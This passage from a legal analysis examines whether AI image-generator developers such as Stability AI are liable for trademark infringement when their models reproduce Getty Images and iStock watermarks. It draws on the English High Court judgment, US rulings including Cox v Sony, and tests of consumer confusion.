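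Stability made two further arguments about trade. It suggested in a footnote that any use was a consumer's private use, but the judge held that this assumed the consumer had total control. It also argued that customers saw the watermarks only after signing up or downloading the model, too late for the sign to influence their choice. The judge rejected this in light of *Iconix*, a recent Supreme Court decision on signs that people see after a sale. She concluded that Stability "offers and puts synthetic images bearing the Signs on the market", and that this was its own commercial communication.

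### How well the reasoning holds up

The reasoning is convincing for the pictures that Stability generated on its own computers. Stability chose the model, ran it for paying customers, checked the result and delivered a picture with Getty's name on it. That seems enough to count as attaching a sign to its goods. Stability may not have meant to do so, but UK trademark law does not require an intention to infringe.

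Downloaded models are a harder case. The test is who controls the act that amounts to use. If that act is putting a sign on a particular picture, it happens on the user's computer, perhaps years after the download, and Stability never learns of it. The judge avoided this problem by describing the act more broadly, as offering pictures to the public through the model, an act Stability did control.

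Suppose, by analogy, that a company sells a printer that occasionally prints "Kodak" in the corner of a customer's holiday photographs. It would be odd to say the customer had used Kodak's mark. It would be natural to blame the manufacturer, but some people would say it had sold a faulty printer, not that it had used the name Kodak every time the fault occurred. The manufacturer probably has used the mark under the judge's approach, because the fault is in the design and customers can do nothing about it. That would extend the law, though the extension seems reasonable.

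Users do not want watermarks, which shows that they do not control them, but not that Stability does. Stability did not want the watermarks either, and a random event may be under nobody's control. Getty also needed evidence that Stability could have prevented them. The history of SDXL provides it, because filtering the training data apparently kept watermarks out of that model's ordinary output. The law requires control because only a person with control can stop the use, so evidence that Stability could have stopped it is good evidence of control.

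The judge's reasoning might not extend to obscure marks. The judge described Stability's control over its training data as "absolute", which is true in the sense that nobody forced Stability to use any particular picture. But a developer can search its data for a famous agency's banner because it knows what to look for, and it would have far more trouble finding every working illustrator's signature among billions of pictures. Owners of obscure marks would therefore be worse off than Getty if a court equated control with the practical ability to prevent a mark from appearing, though not if it was enough that the developer had chosen the data. The judge did not need to choose between these tests, because Getty's watermark was both common and removable.

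A higher court seems unlikely to settle this question in this case. When the High Court of Justice refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, it recorded the company's three main grounds. Two concerned the evidence of UK activity, and the third concerned the average consumer. None directly challenged the finding about control.

### Limits of the English finding

After the judgment, Getty announced that responsibility for such marks "lies with the model provider", according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Getty's statement goes further than the judgment, which did not hold Stability responsible for every copy of its models.

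The exception was CompVis's release of versions 1.1 to 1.4 for download. Getty asked the High Court of Justice to treat this release as Stability's own, pointing to emails in which Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote of "our cutting edge open image model", and to announcements on Stability's website with links to the download pages. The judge thought collaborators would naturally write "our", and that the links only told people where to find the files. The files were on pages CompVis controlled, under a licence that named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners.

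Stability's funding of these versions did not make it a direct infringer either, because a company does not directly infringe a trademark by funding, directing or commissioning someone else's act. It may be jointly liable with that person, but Getty had expressly said it was not claiming joint liability. There was no such dispute over version 2, because Stability trained the model from scratch and published the files on its own pages.

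Much therefore depends on whose web page hosts the files. Two weeks before the public release, an engineer at Hugging Face suggested giving the academic model a different name from Stability's service, so that people would not blame the service, which had safeguards, for what the unprotected model produced. Stability kept the shared name and still escaped direct liability for the academic release. A developer that wanted to distance itself from a model could presumably do so more carefully, although it would then have to consider the risk of joint liability.

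The finding also concerned watermarks, which lie on top of a picture, and a logo on an object *in* the picture may be different. In *Trebor Bassett v The FA*, a 1990s case, a confectionery company had published cards with photographs of England footballers, whose shirts carried the team's three-lions badge. The court held that the company had not used the badge as a sign for its cards, since it appeared only because the players were wearing it. The judge in Getty's case said a watermark was in no way comparable to the badge. A swoosh on a generated running shoe is much closer to it, and a developer could argue that the swoosh describes the shoe and doesn't indicate who made the picture. The argument would be weaker if the logo appeared on a blank wall or in the corner of the frame.

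### Use in commerce in the United States

The Lanham Act imposes liability on anyone who, without consent, uses an imitation of a registered mark "in commerce" in connection with selling, offering, distributing or advertising goods or services, if confusion is likely. It does not require intent to infringe. American courts have been more willing than the CJEU to find that a technology company has used a mark. In *Rescuecom v. Google* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York allowed a computer-repair company to sue Google for recommending and selling its name to advertisers as a keyword. Google had done much the same in *Google France*, where the CJEU held that it had not used the marks.

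Stability argued in its motion to dismiss Getty's California case that Getty had not shown any use in commerce. Getty replied that Stability displayed the marks on its models' output, which it made available to potential buyers of a competing service. *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records both arguments, but Judge Thompson then discussed only whether viewers might be confused. She let the claim proceed, so she must have thought that Getty had sufficiently alleged use, but she did not say what counts as use when a mark appears by accident.

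Her rulings on the other claims give some indication of how she might approach it. Getty's claim about false copyright information failed because it required an intention to help or conceal copyright infringement, and Getty seemed to concede in its complaint that the watermarks were "incidental byproducts" of overfitting or memorisation. Trademark infringement does not depend on intention, so the same complaint was good enough for that claim even if the watermarks were accidental.

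On the claim of false designation of origin, the judge also held that the generated pictures were Stability's own goods, since users on various subscription tiers had paid to generate them. She described Stability as having "distributed" pictures with distorted Getty watermarks. If she takes the same view after hearing evidence, Stability will find it hard to argue that only its users used the marks, at least for pictures made through its paid services. However, her reasoning is short, and she gave it on a different question.

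Getty also alleges that Stability knows about the watermarks. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) suggests that a developer's failure to fix a known problem may strengthen the owner's case. That failure might well influence how much a court orders the developer to pay. But direct infringement does not depend on knowledge, which matters more when the owner accuses the developer of helping someone else infringe.

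A useful American comparison is print-on-demand, where a company prints a design on a shirt or mug only after a customer orders it. *Ohio State University v. Redbubble* (2021) concerned an online marketplace where independent artists had uploaded designs with the university's marks. Redbubble did not draw the designs or print the shirts, but it arranged for other firms to make and deliver them, took the customers' payments and put its own branding on the packaging. A lower court treated Redbubble as a go-between and dismissed the university's case. The federal appeals court for Ohio and some neighbouring states reversed that decision, reasoning that Redbubble did more than help artists sell existing goods, because the shirts would never have existed without its business. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine how much control Redbubble had.

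A hosted image generator resembles Redbubble in this respect, because the picture does not exist until the customer asks for it and the host's computers make it. A trademark owner's argument about an unprompted mark is stronger than the university's in one way, because Redbubble's artists had chosen the marks and Redbubble had added none. But it is also weaker because Redbubble's customers paid for a particular shirt whose design they had seen, while a subscriber to an image generator pays for access and may throw the picture away. The decision does not bind the Californian court, and the appeals court did not finally decide whether Redbubble had infringed.

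### Applying the tests

The question is easiest to answer when the developer hosts the generator and the user didn't ask for the mark. If a DreamStudio user asks for a temple garden and receives a clear Getty watermark, Stability has used the sign under the English judgment. An American court would probably reach the same conclusion if it followed Judge Thompson's description of Stability as the distributor.

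The English reasoning could also apply to a host that did not train the model. The judge held that Stability took responsibility for the CompVis versions, including their training data, when it offered them through its own services. A small company that builds an app around a free model might therefore be using marks that it could not have filtered out of the training pictures. It could distinguish itself from Stability, which had funded the model and been involved in its development. The trademark owner would answer that the company could have checked the finished pictures and chose to sell the service anyway.

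The developer has less control if the user downloads the model and runs it at home. The English judge acknowledged this but still held that Stability was using the marks in version 2, because it had trained the weights and written the code, and the user had no more control over an unwanted watermark at home than on DreamStudio. The question is more open in the United States. Judge Thompson's reasoning about goods referred to paying subscribers, and it is unclear whether a free download would count as distributing the pictures that somebody later makes with the model. Judge William Orrick considered a related question in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a Californian copyright case that artists brought against several companies, some of which had built Stable Diffusion into their own products. He said that the choice between direct infringement and inducement would depend on how the model works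 and how others implement it, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). The same facts would matter in a trademark case.

Sometimes a third party downloads a model and trains it further on its own pictures. If those pictures carry a mark that the original model had never learned, the original developer had no control over the mark and should not be liable for using it. The third party resembles the independent websites in *Daimler*, which acted on their own initiative. If the mark was already in the original model and survived the extra training, both companies contributed to it. A court would then need evidence of where the mark came from, such as a comparison of what both versions produce from the same prompts. If the original model draws the watermark and the third party offers the retrained version to customers, the third party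 is the more obvious defendant, because it is now putting the pictures on the market. The original developer could still be liable for its own release.

It is hardest to decide who is using a mark when the user requested it. A user who types "with the Getty Images logo" has chosen the mark, so the owner can't rely on the point about unwanted watermarks. The English judge said that people's view of who is responsible for a picture may depend on whether they deliberately tried to generate it. She did not have to decide what follows from that, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers it unclear whether a developer would be using a mark that the user had specified. Farid's evidence supports both sides, because the user controls the request but the developer trained a model that can draw the logo and decided whether to block the prompt. *Redbubble* may help owners in the United States,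 since the artists in that case had also chosen the marks deliberately.

European copyright cases show that courts may hold a developer liable for output that a user requested. A court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright when its chatbot reproduced song lyrics at users' request, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the CJEU has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright in news articles. These cases do not apply easily to trademarks, because copyright infringement depends on who reproduced the work, while a trademark owner must also show that the developer used the sign in its own commercial communication. A user who asked for a logo is unlikely to see it as a message from the developer.

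If the developer is not using a mark that the user requested, the user may be, but only if they are acting in the course of trade. A business that requests a fake logo for its packaging would be, but someone who wants a picture of a friend in a branded football shirt would not. In the second case, there may be no direct infringer in the UK unless somebody later uses the picture commercially.

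## Secondary liability: when the developer only supplies the tool

If the user or publisher uses a mark, its owner can still sue the developer for helping that person infringe. This claim is usually harder to win. A direct infringer can be liable without knowing or intending anything wrong, but a company that only helped must usually have known something about the infringement. The owner must also show that the user or publisher infringed, and a picture made for fun may not infringe.

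### The American test

The Lanham Act does not mention liability for helping someone else infringe, so American judges have developed the rules. The leading case is *Inwood v. Ives*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. Ives sold a prescription drug called Cyclospasmol. After its patent expired, several companies began selling generic versions and, according to the opinion, intentionally copied the colours of Ives's capsules. Ives complained that some pharmacists were dispensing the generic capsules under the Cyclospasmol name. The Court had to decide when the pharmacists' suppliers would also be liable for that misuse.

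In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it intentionally induces someone to infringe a trademark, or if it continues to supply its product to someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) traces the continued-supply rule to a 1946 case that Coca-Cola lost. Some bars had served another company's cola to customers who asked for Coca-Cola. The court held that the other company did not have to stop selling to bars merely because some of them might make that substitution.

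In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York applied the *Inwood* test to an online marketplace. eBay knew that some of the Tiffany jewellery on its site was counterfeit, but the court held that this general knowledge was not enough to make it liable. Liability required eBay to know of particular infringing listings or sellers and fail to act, and eBay had promptly removed the listings that Tiffany reported. The court added that a company cannot escape liability through wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding finding out.

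Other courts have accepted more general knowledge, especially in cases against landlords and flea market operators. In a 2019 case, the eyewear company Luxottica warned a shopping mall's owners that unnamed subtenants might be selling counterfeits. The appeals court thought a jury could reasonably expect the owners to have taken a quick look at the mall's 130 booths. A different appeals court, whose rulings bind the Californian judge in Getty's case, has moved closer to *Tiffany*. In a 2023 case against Redbubble, it held that a company has a duty to act only on specific infringements it knows or has reason to know about.

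Vicarious liability depends on the defendant's relationship with the infringer and does not require knowledge. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that, in copyright law, it applies to a defendant who has the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it. A host that charges subscribers and can close their accounts might meet that test. The trademark test is narrower and requires something like a partnership between the defendant and the infringer, or joint ownership or control of the infringing product. A subscriber who sells prints is a customer of the host rather than a partner. The trademark owner could argue that the host and the subscriber jointly control the picture, but an owner who can prove that probably also has a good claim for direct infringement.

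### *Cox v. Sony*

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the equivalent rule in copyright law, in a case involving Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, Cox received 163,148 notices that its customers' connections had been used to infringe copyright. Sony and other music companies sued Cox for continuing to serve those customers, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

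The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's copyright infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service "is tailored to that infringement", meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had no good reason to rule out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

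An ordinary image generator has many lawful uses, so under this rule a trademark owner would normally have to prove inducement. The obvious evidence would be advertising, such as a developer promoting its generator with pictures of counterfeit handbags. A narrower tool could still count as tailored to infringement. In May 2026 a judge in California let authors pursue a copyright claim against the chipmaker NVIDIA over scripts that allegedly had no purpose except to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains, the plaintiffs targeted the scripts, not the much broader software toolkit that included them. A trademark owner might similarly target an add-on trained only to draw one company's logo, although even that could have lawful uses.

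The law is less clear when a host ignores specific complaints. Frankfurt Kurnit also describes a photographer's case against Twitter, which allegedly ignored more than 100 takedown notices. The judge let the claim proceed, distinguishing Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. But in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) expect platforms to argue that they did not intend any infringement, even after specific notice.

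### Whether *Cox* applies to trademarks

No court appears to have decided this question by early December 2026. The closest case is *Pepaj v. Barcode*, in which a federal court in Washington, DC, dismissed a trademark claim against an alleged infringer's commercial landlord in July. The judge found it unnecessary to decide whether the *Cox* standard applied, but noted that the claim would not have come close to meeting it.

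Bernstein and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton think *Cox* will probably influence trademark law. Judges created the rules on secondary liability in both copyright and trademark law from the same general principles, and platforms have much the same difficulty policing their users in either field. The Supreme Court also said in 1984 that the trademark test was narrower than the copyright one. If *Inwood* stays as it is, trademark owners will now have an easier claim than copyright owners.

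The main argument against extending *Cox* is that *Inwood* is a Supreme Court decision about trademarks, and *Cox* did not mention it. Lower courts must follow *Inwood* until the Supreme Court changes it. They have more freedom in interpreting "reason to know", and *Cox* seems most likely to have an effect there. They could adopt the stricter version of the test in the 1984 decision, in which the supplier "knew" that a particular merchant was mislabelling its product. For now, a developer that keeps helping a customer after receiving a detailed complaint about that customer's counterfeits takes a much greater risk under trademark law than under copyright law.

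### Joint liability in the UK

In English law, someone who does not personally infringe a trademark may still be jointly liable for procuring the infringement (causing or persuading another person to commit it) or for taking part in a common design (a shared plan to do the infringing act). In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, the Supreme Court decided what such a person must know to be liable.

Kashif and Bushra Ahmed were directors of a company that infringed the trademarks of the Beverly Hills Polo Club brand by selling clothes with the words "Santa Monica Polo Club" and pictures of polo players. The lower courts held the Ahmeds jointly liable without finding that they knew, or should have known, that buyers were likely to be confused. The Ahmeds won their appeal to the UK Supreme Court. The court's summary of the judgment, *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), explains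 that the company could infringe innocently, but an accessory is liable only if they know the "essential facts" that make the other person's act wrongful.

The judgment does not list all of those facts. If the claim depends on confusion, the accessory must at least know of the registered mark and that the sign is likely to confuse people, according to Hogarth Chambers' *Supreme Court says accessory liability for strict liability torts requires knowledge* (2024). A developer could learn of the registration from a letter sent by the mark's owner. It would be harder to prove that the developer knew how buyers would understand a picture it had never seen, used on goods it did not know about.

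Knowledge of infringement is also not enough by itself to make a supplier liable. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad*, a 1988 copyright case, record companies sued the maker of a twin-deck cassette recorder that made home copying easy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Amstrad was not jointly liable for its customers' copying, because they decided how to use the machine. English law therefore has no close equivalent of the *Inwood* rule on continued supply. A trademark owner would have to show that the developer did more than sell the user a subscription, either by encouraging the user to infringe or by joining in a plan to do so.

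### When nobody has infringed

Suppose a cyclist in Leeds asks a hosted generator for a poster of a mountain race. A real bicycle maker's logo appears in the sky, although the prompt did not mention it. She prints the poster and hangs it in her hall. Suppose also that a court decides the developer did not itself use the logo, although an English court found otherwise for Getty's watermarks.

The cyclist has not infringed the trademark, because she has not used the logo in the course of trade. The developer therefore has not assisted an infringement, even if it had received a hundred complaints about that logo. The result would probably be the same in the United States, since the Lanham Act also requires a commercial connection. Under copyright law, copying can infringe even if the copier is not trading, so Cox's customers could infringe by sharing songs from their homes.

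If the cyclist sells prints of the poster online, and buyers are likely to think they come from the bicycle maker, she is using the logo in trade. It is no defence that she never asked for the logo. The developer is still unlikely to be liable, because it made the picture without knowing that she would sell it.

The answer under American law could change if the bicycle maker sent the developer a link to the seller's shop and identified her account. If the developer then kept making posters with the logo for her, it would be continuing to supply a known infringer, as in *Inwood*. In England, the notice would help to prove knowledge, but the developer would still not have persuaded her to sell the posters or planned the sales with her.

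This outcome is harsh on the cyclist, who may be liable for a logo she did not request while the company whose model drew it is not. *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (Geddes, 2024) suggests that copyright law may be more lenient toward innocent users. Someone who asks for "a male superhero" and gets Captain America, for example, may not be liable. The cyclist could have noticed the logo before selling the prints, so there is some case for holding her responsible. But it seems wrong to hold only her responsible, which is a good reason to treat the developer as a direct user of unprompted marks.

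### What a developer has to know

Developers often know in general terms that their models draw other companies' marks. Stability's staff were discussing Getty watermarks in early 2023, and Judge Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged such knowledge in the Californian case, according to LexBlog. But under *Tiffany*, where eBay also knew that it had a counterfeiting problem, general knowledge would not make a developer liable for infringements by users it had never heard of.

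An owner could reply that keeping out watermarks is a different problem from removing counterfeits. eBay had to examine individual listings to separate fake Tiffany jewellery from genuine pieces, but a developer may be able to keep a watermark out of every picture without identifying any infringer. Bernstein and colleagues cite *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com*, a 2013 case between two contact-lens retailers. The federal appeals court in Denver did not require the defendant to know the particular offender, because it could stop the practice without that knowledge and without affecting legitimate conduct. That reasoning applies well to unprompted watermarks, although the owner would still have to prove that some user had infringed.

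A complaint about one prompt gives the developer more to act on. If someone reports that "vector art" produces iStock watermarks, the developer can test the phrase in a few minutes. But a prompt doesn't identify particular goods from a particular seller, as an eBay listing does. Anyone can type it, and the picture will be different each time. The complaint therefore shows that the model has a fault, not that any user is infringing. A complaint that linked to a shop selling one of the pictures would be much stronger evidence of specific knowledge.

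Ignoring such a complaint is not necessarily wilful blindness. Ochoa explains that in patent law, a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes wrongdoing is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If trademark courts used the same definition, leaving an email unanswered might not be enough, but telling staff not to open trademark complaints probably would be.

If one account asks for 300 handbag labels with a fashion house's logo, the host has a particular customer to investigate, whereas 10,000 users asking once each shows that the logo is popular. White & Case's *The Cox effect* observes that online marketplaces can often trace an infringement to an individual account, while Cox could not tell which person was using a shared connection. A host that requires users to log in is in the same position as the marketplaces. The number of requests still proves little,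 since the customer may be the fashion house's own advertising agency. A prompt that mentions "replica bags" would be stronger evidence of counterfeiting.

It is also unclear whether a company knows what is in its logs if no employee has read them. A host might have "reason to know" of a pattern that its software had already flagged, but a court that required actual knowledge would probably want evidence that a person had seen the pattern. The question hardly arises for downloaded models, because the developer doesn't see the prompts and has usually stopped supplying anything to the user.

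### Whether developers should have to filter after a complaint

Some of these difficulties would disappear if the law imposed a notice-and-filter duty. Once an owner had reported a mark, the host would have to take reasonable steps to keep it out of future pictures. This duty would go further than the American notice-and-takedown system for copyright, under which a website removes the specific item reported. That system does not cover trademarks, although courts often consider similar policies when applying *Inwood*.

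The best argument for the duty comes from a principle that Cotropia and Gibson find behind *Cox*. According to Sprigman (2026), who reviews their article on the case in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, they ask whether a provider can prevent infringement without also harming lawful uses. The maker of a video recorder could prevent infringement only by taking the machine off the market, which would end the lawful uses too. YouTube can look at a reported video and remove it. The host of an image generator resembles YouTube in this respect, because it can check both the prompt and the picture. Geddes makes a similar argument about copyright, pointing out that companies that deploy models can block prompts or make a model "forget" certain content while leaving the rest of the service available.

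The duty would also fall on the party best placed to prevent the problem, since one change by the host could prevent thousands of marked pictures. Without the duty, the mark's owner would have to pursue users one at a time, and many of them never wanted the mark.

However, a filter often cannot distinguish lawful uses of a logo from unlawful ones. The same logo might appear in the owner's advertisement, a news illustration, a parody or a picture for somebody's bedroom wall. A host that risked being sued whenever it ignored a complaint would have reason to block all of these uses. The US government made a similar point in *Cox*, that internet providers would have had an incentive to cut off customers after a notice. Filters also make mistakes, as the tests of brand detectors showed, and some brand names, such as Apple and Puma, are ordinary words. A small company running somebody else's model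 might struggle to filter thousands of brands.

American courts have generally been unwilling to impose duties of this kind. Goldman (2026), in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, notes that they have routinely rejected demands for "staydown", which would require a platform to keep reported material from reappearing. The case he discusses was a weak test because the claimant had no lawyer and eBay had acted on the notices.

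The case for a duty to filter is strongest for unprompted watermarks. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a false Getty watermark that they didn't ask for, and if the filter blocks a legitimate image by mistake, the host can generate another. For requested logos, it would be more sensible to require the host to act against an account once it has good evidence that the customer is selling counterfeits. Neither duty would do much about models that people have already downloaded.

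Voluntary filtering helps a developer show that it is not encouraging infringement, just as Cox benefited from having warned and suspended its customers. But filtering is also evidence of control, as with Stability's filtering for SDXL, and this helps a trademark owner who claims direct infringement.

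## Whether viewers are likely to be confused

A trademark claim usually depends on what people think when they see the sign, whether the owner sues the developer or the user. Someone who asks for a picture of a temple garden and gets one with Getty's name across it might think that Getty supplied the picture, that Getty licensed its photographs to Stability for training, or that the software made a mistake. The English judge found that some of the watermarks were infringing because enough users would believe Getty had supplied the picture or licensed its photographs.

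### Identical signs and similar signs

Section 10(1) of the Trade Marks Act 1994 applies when the sign and the goods or services are both identical to those in the registration, which lawyers call double identity. Confusion is presumed in such cases, but not when the match is only close, and Stability did not try to rebut the presumption. For there to be infringement, viewers must still be liable to take the sign as indicating where the goods come from. If everyone recognised a watermark as a software fault, it would not infringe even if it matched the mark exactly.

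Courts define "identical" narrowly. A sign is identical to a mark if it reproduces every element without changes or additions, or if the differences are so slight that the average consumer may not notice them. In an earlier case, a court held that "Web-Sphere" was identical to the registered mark WEBSPHERE because buyers would overlook the hyphen. A noticeably different script and an extra name would probably make a sign only similar. Courts can be strict because an owner who fails under section 10(1) may still succeed under section 10(2).

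The goods or services must match too, so the High Court compared the wording of the registrations with what Stability supplied. Pictures in the style of vector art counted as "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics", which iStock's registration covered. DreamStudio counted as "digital imaging services", which several of the registrations covered. But the judge refused to call a generated picture a photograph, even though some users do. She compared this with an older case in which jam did not count as a dessert sauce, although people sometimes put it on desserts.

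Section 10(2) covers a sign identical or similar to the mark, used on identical or similar goods or services, if the public is likely to be confused. The judge considers all the relevant circumstances together. Confusion is more likely if the mark is highly distinctive, and a close resemblance between the mark and the sign can make up for a weaker resemblance between the goods. The average consumer rarely sees the mark and the sign side by side, so has to rely on an imperfect memory of the mark.

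There must be a risk that people will believe the goods come from the same business or from businesses with an economic link, such as a licence. It is not enough for the sign to bring the mark to mind. The owner has to show that a significant proportion of people would be confused, but not that most would.

In the United States, the owner of a registered mark must show likely confusion whether or not the sign is an exact copy. Federal courts in California usually consider eight factors from *AMF v. Sleekcraft Boats*, a 1979 dispute between the makers of Slickcraft and Sleekcraft boats:

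- the strength of the mark
- how closely related the two businesses' goods are
- how similar the mark and the sign are
- any evidence of actual confusion
- whether the businesses sell through the same channels
- how much care buyers take
- the defendant's intent in choosing the sign
- the likelihood that either business will expand into the other's market

The list is not exhaustive, and a court can give some factors more weight than others. Intent is hard to apply when a generator adds a mark unprompted, because nobody chose the mark. The lack of intent probably helps the developer a little, but a trademark owner can win without proving intent to deceive.

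### The four images

Because the watermarks varied so much, the High Court had ordered before the trial that the marks be compared with the signs in four pictures. Getty's legal team had made two of them for the case, and ordinary users had made the other two.

| Picture | Made by | Prompt | Model | Sign | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceships | Getty's legal team | A "vector art" prompt | Version 1.2 | "iStock", repeated | Identical |
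| Dreaming | Ordinary user | Included "vector art" | Unknown | "iStock" | Identical |
| First Japanese Temple Garden | Ordinary user | Japanese temple garden | Version 2.1 | "imaiges" instead of "images" | Highly similar |
| Obama | Getty's legal team | A caption from Getty | Version 2.1 | "gettyimages" with an apostrophe at the end | Set aside |

The iStock signs were the easiest to decide. ISTOCK was registered as a word, so the registration covered it in any typeface, and the judge found the signs identical to the mark in appearance, sound and meaning. Stability objected that the watermarks in the Spaceships image were part of the scene, because some ships flew in front of them. The judge thought this would make no difference to the average consumer, especially as other copies of the watermark were unobstructed. Getty's lawyers had generated the image, but she accepted it as a realistic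 example of what users might produce because ordinary users also typed "vector art" in their prompts.

The temple garden image was harder to judge. Getty described the extra mark in "imaiges" as a barely visible shadow that might be part of the scenery. The judge looked at the picture on her own screen and saw an additional "i" that was no fainter than the letters around it. The extra letter changed how the word sounded and looked, and a user paying moderate attention might notice it. The sign was therefore not identical to Getty's mark, but it was similar enough to meet section 10(2)'s similarity requirement.

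A consumer can notice that a word is misspelled and still think Getty had something to do with the picture. Small differences between the mark and the sign can therefore matter under the identity test without ruling out confusion, which depends on what the viewer believes about the businesses.

The Obama picture had the clearest Getty sign. The sign differed from the registered words only by the apostrophe and a missing space, and the judge said she would have found it identical if she had taken it into account. She set it aside because the legal team had copied a Getty caption into the prompt, and there was no evidence that ordinary users of Stable Diffusion did this.

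None of the other watermarks from ordinary users supplied the missing evidence. Stability showed the judge six more with Getty's name. One was the alien landscape, which Getty had already conceded was too distorted, and the others had extra letters or an "m" with three arches. After seeing a draft of the judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more pictures from "news photo" prompts, a kind of prompt she had accepted as realistic. She refused because Getty could have made arguments about those pictures at trial but had not.

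The outcome depended on both the version of the model and the mark:

| Model | iStock marks | Getty Images marks |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, where Stability hosted it | Infringement under sections 10(1) and 10(2) | No infringement found |
| Version 2 | No infringement found | Infringement under section 10(2) only |
| SDXL and version 1.6 | No infringement found | No infringement found |

The top right-hand result is negative because Getty had not relied on a suitable example. The judge accepted that version 1 had drawn Getty Images watermarks for users in the UK, and the result does not mean that those watermarks were harmless. The other negative results were due to a lack of evidence that ordinary UK users had encountered the watermarks in question.

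The judgment is slightly inconsistent about the scope of the successful claims. The main analysis finds infringement under section 10(1) only for Spaceships, because nobody knew which model had generated Dreaming, but the closing summary names both pictures. The analysis also finds infringement by version 2.1, while the summary refers to version 2 as a whole. The narrower statements fit the evidence better. Either way, another watermark from the same model would not automatically infringe, because it might be less legible or appear on an odder picture.

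### What different users would believe

Both sides agreed that at least three kinds of average consumer were relevant, one for each way of using Stable Diffusion. People who downloaded the model were technically skilled and would read the model card, which describes the model and its intended uses. Users of Stability's developer platform were also skilled, though less so. DreamStudio users needed no special knowledge.

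Getty argued that members of the public would pay little attention to a picture, while Stability argued that everyone would pay the closest attention because they were creating pictures to their own specifications. The judge decided that all users would pay at least moderate attention and that some, such as people preparing a work presentation, would pay more.

Stability also argued that a reasonably careful person would read the licence before downloading the model. It relied on a recent case about Morley's, a chain of fried-chicken shops, in which the Court of Appeal held that a judge should not have focused on drunk late-night customers. Stability took this to mean that the law does not protect careless people, however many there are. The High Court judge saw no sensible comparison between a drunk customer and someone who does not click through to a dense licence that the download page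 never told them to read.

The judge found that skilled users understood that watermarks came from the training pictures, so they were unlikely to think that Getty had supplied the generated picture. A significant proportion would still think that Getty and Stability had some connection, for example that Getty had licensed its photographs for training. Many DreamStudio users did not know how the model had been trained. A significant proportion of them might believe either that Getty had supplied the picture or that it had an arrangement with Stability, because they would not expect a large company to let somebody else use its pictures and name without permission.

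Confusion about licensing is therefore essential to the judgment, because it is the only kind that applies to every group of users. In the usual trademark case, a shopper buys the wrong brand, but a trademark can also indicate a supplier. A chip maker's sticker on a laptop suggests that the chip maker does business with the laptop's manufacturer, not that it built the laptop. If the two companies had no such relationship, the sticker would mislead buyers about something that might affect their choice. A Getty watermark could similarly suggest that the model learned from good photographs and that its pictures are legally safe to use.

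The finding is convincing for DreamStudio users but less so for skilled users. Many of the Reddit users whose posts were in evidence said, correctly, that Stable Diffusion had been trained on Getty's pictures. They were mistaken only if they also thought Getty had agreed to this. The judge acknowledged that some seemed to know it had not, while others did not mention permission. Someone who knows that developers collected billions of pictures from the web has less reason to assume that every owner consented.

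Belief in a licence may be more natural now than in 2022, because Getty has its own image generator and a user might reasonably suppose that it also works with other AI companies. But a user who has followed the litigation would know that Getty objected to Stability's training.

### The October 2022 message

The best evidence of actual confusion was a message that an American user sent to Getty on 1 October 2022. The user had found a prompt that put an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures, and asked Getty, "Are these images legal to use in my projects?" and "How does Stable Diffusion go about licensing material from you?"

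The judge inferred that the user who wrote to Getty believed that Stability had a licence and that the watermark might prohibit use of the pictures. When Getty replied that it had no affiliation with Stable Diffusion, the user answered, "I kind of assumed as much", and asked Getty to explain the pictures. Stability argued that this answer showed the user had never believed in a connection. The judge disagreed, because the user had been unsure enough to write and still wanted to know how the pictures could have come about without a licence.

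Both readings are plausible, because the question about licensing assumes that a licence exists, but people sometimes ask such a question when they suspect there isn't one. Getty had removed the writer's name and contact details from the document and did not call the writer as a witness, so nobody could ask what the message meant. The message is better evidence that a watermark can make a user wonder about a licence than that the user firmly believed in one.

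Stability argued that a real problem would have produced many more such messages, given that Getty has about 700,000 customers. The judge was not surprised that there were so few. A DreamStudio user normally received four pictures at a time and could easily generate more, so most people would discard a marked picture without writing to anyone. English courts can also find that confusion is likely without evidence that anyone was actually confused, because the judge may assess how an ordinary buyer would react. The message supported her conclusion but was not essential to it.

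### Why knowing that the picture is artificial was not enough

Stability's name appeared when DreamStudio users registered and logged in, and it was also in the web address and at the top of the page. Users then pressed a button marked "Dream" to make a picture. Stability argued that nobody who had done all this would think the picture came from Getty, and that a real partnership would have been announced on the page.

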